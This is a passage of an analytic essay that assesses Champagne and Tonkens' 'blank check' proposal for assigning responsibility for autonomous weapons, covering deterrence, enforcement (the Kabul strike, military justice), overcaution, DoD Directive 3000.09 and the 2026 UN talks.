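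This is a sensible retreat from the original paper's noncausal link. They suggest the connection could be "modal" instead of causal, meaning it concerns what would have happened otherwise. But on one leading theory, which Kiener mentions in his discussion of shared responsibility, causing something is making this sort of difference to whether it happens. The connection also holds only if the army would otherwise have left the robot switched off. If another officer was waiting to sign, the massacre might have happened anyway.

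Their example of the Pope also suggests that activation matters more than the signature. They say nobody can vouch for the Pope because he is already responsible for himself. That explanation does not rule out a bystander publicly accepting responsibility for an enemy's autonomous aircraft, since the aircraft cannot be responsible for itself. Yet the bystander's declaration seems just as empty, presumably because the bystander has no say in whether the aircraft flies.

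### What the signature adds

If activating the weapon is what connects a person to the harm, she may be responsible without signing anything. Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that commanders have enough control to be responsible. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where she gives a certain order, and in none where she doesn't. She therefore controls whether the weapon is out there choosing targets, and so controls the risk, but she does not control whether it bombs these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation it might choose other targets or none.

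Himmelreich describes a killer whose machine randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which captive dies, but he is plainly responsible. In a more innocent example, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. She must answer for taking the risk, but she is to blame only if her decision was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich applies the same reasoning to a weapon that deliberately attacks illegitimate targets, since a commander can foresee that it might.

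The commander's case is closer to the rescue than to the killer's machine. The killer's machine murders someone whatever it does, whereas a commander may reasonably expect a well-tested weapon to attack only lawful targets. Himmelreich does not specify how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk the commander controls.

Kiener's dilemma can be restated for the decision to deploy, although he does not put it quite this way. If knowingly releasing a machine that may choose to massacre prisoners is already reckless, the president deserves blame for her recklessness, and would deserve at least as much if she had released it without signing. If releasing it is not reckless, because the tests were thorough and the alternatives were worse, signing does not make it reckless.

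Champagne and Tonkens come close to accepting the first possibility. They say that others can speak of negligence or undue risk because the signer knows of the danger. But then her knowledge and decision make her blameworthy, and she had both without the signature.

They also say that the signer has promised a happy outcome, which suggests a way out of the dilemma. Breaking a promise is ordinarily wrong, so the signature might create a fault that would not otherwise exist. But the signer would then be at fault for breaking a promise, not for what the weapon did. If an engineer guarantees that a bridge will stand and an unforeseeable earthquake destroys it, she has broken her word. She may have been rash to give the guarantee, and she may owe compensation, but she has not killed the people on the bridge.

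The signature would still be useful as evidence. A president who has signed a statement that the aircraft chooses its own targets cannot later claim that nobody told her. If deploying it was reckless, the statement would make the recklessness much easier to prove.

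## Whether armed forces would hold the signer to account

A signed statement makes recklessness easier to prove only if somebody brings a case. But Champagne and Tonkens also expect the signature to help prevent harm. They argue that a commander who faces punishment for a robot's crimes will work hard to make sure it behaves. If she is uneasy about what it might do in the confusion of war, she has an excellent reason not to use it. In 2023 they added that she would want to train a learning robot for as long as possible before releasing it.

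They think the other ways of assigning responsibility give nobody this incentive. People who frame someone else know they will go free, and blaming the robot draws attention away from the people who released it. Scapegoating and martyrdom both come too late to prevent the harm.

This argument can succeed even if Kiener is right that signing cannot make a faultless person blameworthy, because a threat can change behaviour even when carrying it out would be unjust. However, the signer has to believe that the threat will be carried out.

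### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official would gain 2 units of whatever she cares about, such as prestige or a quick victory, by deploying an autonomous weapon. The weapon has a 5% chance of committing an atrocity, and she would lose 100 units if punished. If punishment always followed an atrocity, she would expect to lose 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, so she would refuse to sign. If it followed only with probability *q*, she would expect to lose 5*q* units. She would sign if 5*q* were less than 2, or *q* below 40%.

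She could also ask for a safer weapon. If punishment were certain, she would sign once the engineers had brought the chance of an atrocity below 2%, which is the effect Champagne and Tonkens hope for. If only one atrocity in ten led to punishment, she would sign as long as the chance was below 20%.

The official doesn't count anyone else's life in this calculation. Suppose a weapon would save no lives and would kill 1,000 people if it committed an atrocity, for an average of 50 deaths. She would still sign for it if the chance of enforcement were 30%. Suppose another weapon would certainly save 20 lives but would kill 40 people if it committed an atrocity, for a net average of 18 lives saved. She would refuse to sign for it if the chance of enforcement were 50%.

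An army could reduce the problem by making the signer's punishment grow with the number of deaths, but it would also have to make her reward grow with the number of lives saved. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that the signer should get the praise for a robot's good deeds, which might help, but people notice a massacre more readily than deaths that were prevented. A decent official would care about the victims anyway, but then she would have a reason to demand safe weapons even if she signed nothing.

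### The Kabul strike

The philosopher Chomanski argued in 2023 that armies would probably not enforce such commitments. He was criticising Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, but he has similar reservations about the blank check.

His main example is a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, shortly before American troops left Afghanistan. It killed ten civilians, including an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike was necessary to stop an attack by Islamic State, then admitted in September that it was a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violations of law but left any discipline to commanders. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, referred the matter to two senior generals, who found no grounds for punishing anyone. He approved their recommendation in December.

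Chomanski thinks armies have little incentive to act differently. He cites a 2014 report in which Amnesty International described US military justice as largely self-policing. Troops had little reason to report possible crimes, and commanders decided whether a case went to trial. A reform that took effect in December 2023 gave independent military prosecutors that decision in murder and manslaughter cases, so this criticism is now partly out of date. Chomanski also doubts that outsiders would apply much pressure, since voters and elected officials know little about foreign policy and only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

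The Kabul strike is imperfect evidence, because people operated the drone and nobody had agreed beforehand to take the blame. The investigators also looked for a violation of the law, whereas a blank check is supposed to make the signer liable even without one. But the Pentagon punished nobody for ten deaths that it had publicly called a mistake, so it seems unlikely to imprison a general whose weapon had passed every test.

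The signer's rank makes enforcement harder still. The highest person in command has no superior who could force them to sign, but also none who could discipline them. Holding a president to account would fall to prosecutors in her own government or a successor's, or to a foreign court.

Bo writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that prosecutions for unlawful attacks are rare in general. Bo knew of none for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems. One reason prosecutions are rare is that the law mainly addresses intended harm. Another is that so many people contribute to an attack that each can feel blameless. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe an analyst who feels the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, and a commander who believes the information was good.

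Because one person would have agreed to answer for the whole chain, a blank check would help with the second problem but not the first. The president's signature does not show that she intended a massacre, so prosecutors could not convict her of a war crime on that basis unless legislators changed the law.

Signing could also become routine. Bo cites a report by +972 magazine on Lavender, an AI system that marked people as targets for bombing. One source said staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, just to check that the target was a man. A president who has signed for a dozen uneventful deployments may not think much harder than that about the next one.

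Champagne and Tonkens concede that powerful people often escape punishment. They reply that this is a problem for every way of assigning responsibility, and that the blank check at least identifies the right person to blame, even if no one punishes her. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to know whom to blame, but it does not defend the claim about deterrence, which depends on what the signer expects to happen to her. Chomanski allows that public criticism and her own conscience might still restrain her, but they would also affect a president who had signed nothing.

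### Too afraid to sign

Chomanski also considers what would happen if armies did enforce the commitment. He compares the signer to an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The agency's critics say people blame it when a drug it approved kills patients, but not when patients die waiting for a drug it was slow to approve. They argue that this makes the agency too cautious, and that its delays may kill more people than they save.

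In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team at the FDA was ready to recommend genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the approval from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on vacation.

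Chomanski imagines a military official, Kay, who could save lives by deploying an autonomous weapon before its ethics audit is complete. The analysis clearly favours deployment, but the army's rules and customs discourage it. Kay waits because she will get the blame if she deploys the weapon and something goes wrong, whereas nobody will blame her for waiting.

Chomanski admits that armies may be bolder than drug regulators, since part of their purpose is to inflict harm. But he gives the example of UN peacekeepers. They were at a nearby base when Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica. The UN later allowed most of its missions to use lethal force to protect civilians, but they hardly ever do. The lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver partly blame peacekeepers' fear of "penalties for action rather than for inaction". Chomanski claims that this fear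 can contribute to failures like the one at Srebrenica, but not that it explains what happened there.

Champagne and Tonkens answer that an army that gives up autonomous robots can still use less autonomous ones. This reply is stronger than it first appears, because nearly every existing weapon is less autonomous than the machines Sparrow describes. A naval gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for permission does not choose its own ends, so a ship could keep it without anyone signing a blank check. The army would lose only the benefits of machines that do choose their own ends, and it is hard to think of a case where only such a machine could save a life.

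Caution would do more harm if an army demanded a blank check for every weapon that selects its own targets. An official might then choose artillery, for which nobody has to sign, even if it would kill more civilians. To prevent this, the army would also have to hold her responsible for the deaths caused by that choice.

An army could also be too lenient at some times and too strict at others. If it punished the signer after televised massacres but protected her after others, officials would learn to fear publicity more than civilian deaths.

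### Approving a weapon and accepting the blame

Champagne and Tonkens say their proposal is not entirely new, because armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command. But existing rules require much less of the person at the top than the proposal would.

Command responsibility depends on what the superior knew. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter standard for military commanders than for civilian superiors. A military commander who fails to act can be liable for crimes by forces under her effective control even if she didn't know about the crimes but should have. A civilian superior is liable only if she knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

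Suppose the president heard that the aircraft had bombed surrendering soldiers but let it fly again, and it carried out a second massacre. The reasoning behind command responsibility would apply well to the second massacre, although a court would have to decide whether a machine can commit a crime as a member of her forces. It would not apply to the first if she had no warning, because knowing that an autonomous machine might do almost anything is probably too vague to count as knowing that a crime is about to happen. She would be liable for both massacres if she had signed a blank check.

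The US Defense Department's rules look more like the blank check because they require senior officials to approve particular weapons. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, once before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The officials must check, among other things, that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

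An official who approves a weapon is responsible for the decision to approve it. If the weapon later massacres prisoners, investigators can ask whether she ignored a failed test or broke the rules, and she has a good defence if her decision was careful and lawful. Someone who signs a blank check accepts blame for the massacre itself, even if she was right to approve the weapon.

The approval rule also depends on which weapons count as autonomous, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Pentagon command for autonomous warfare, to be led by a four-star officer. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep up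 with technology. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set deadlines for establishing it by early December. Its commander would be an obvious person to ask to sign a blank check. But an officer whose success depends on getting weapons into service quickly has more to gain from signing, so it would take a greater threat of punishment to make that officer refuse.

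International talks have also focused on people's decisions. Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced a draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, which says that individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons. It adds that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and that states must ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command. This clearly covers an officer's decision to launch a weapon, but less clearly makes the officer responsible for what the weapon then decides.

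Other proposals would keep Sparrow's machines out of war. Human Rights Watch (2026) supported a paragraph in a later draft under which only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and someone could always deactivate it. A machine that met these conditions could hardly choose its own ends. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The blank check proposal conflicts with that view because it is meant to provide accountability where control is missing.

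ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States say existing law is enough, while other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability. The UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the accord's legal status remains unsettled. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block the accord. A government that wanted blank checks could still introduce them for its own forces.

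### Whether officers would sign and the public would blame them

Champagne and Tonkens hoped that a survey of officers' willingness to sign might halt the weapons' development. They did not carry out the survey themselves, and their 2023 paper reports no results from one.

A survey of officers would be informative only if it stated how likely punishment was. In the invented example, the same official refuses to sign if she expects punishment half the time but signs if she expects it a third of the time. Even if a large majority of officers refused, the army might still deploy the weapon, because it needs only one willing person of sufficient rank. That person may well be the one who worries least about the weapon or is most confident of escaping punishment.

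Enforcement would also depend on whether the public blamed the signer. Champagne and Tonkens cite *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), in which Kneer and Stuart gave about 350 people a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The system's abilities varied between participants. Many were willing to blame the system, especially if they thought it knew about the risk. The results also suggested that people shift more blame from the human user to the system when it is more sophisticated.

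If people react to weapons in the same way, they will be least inclined to blame the signer for the machines the blank check is meant to cover. But nobody in the fertiliser story had publicly agreed to take the blame. Researchers could test whether such an agreement matters by describing the same massacre to two groups and telling only one of them that the president had signed.
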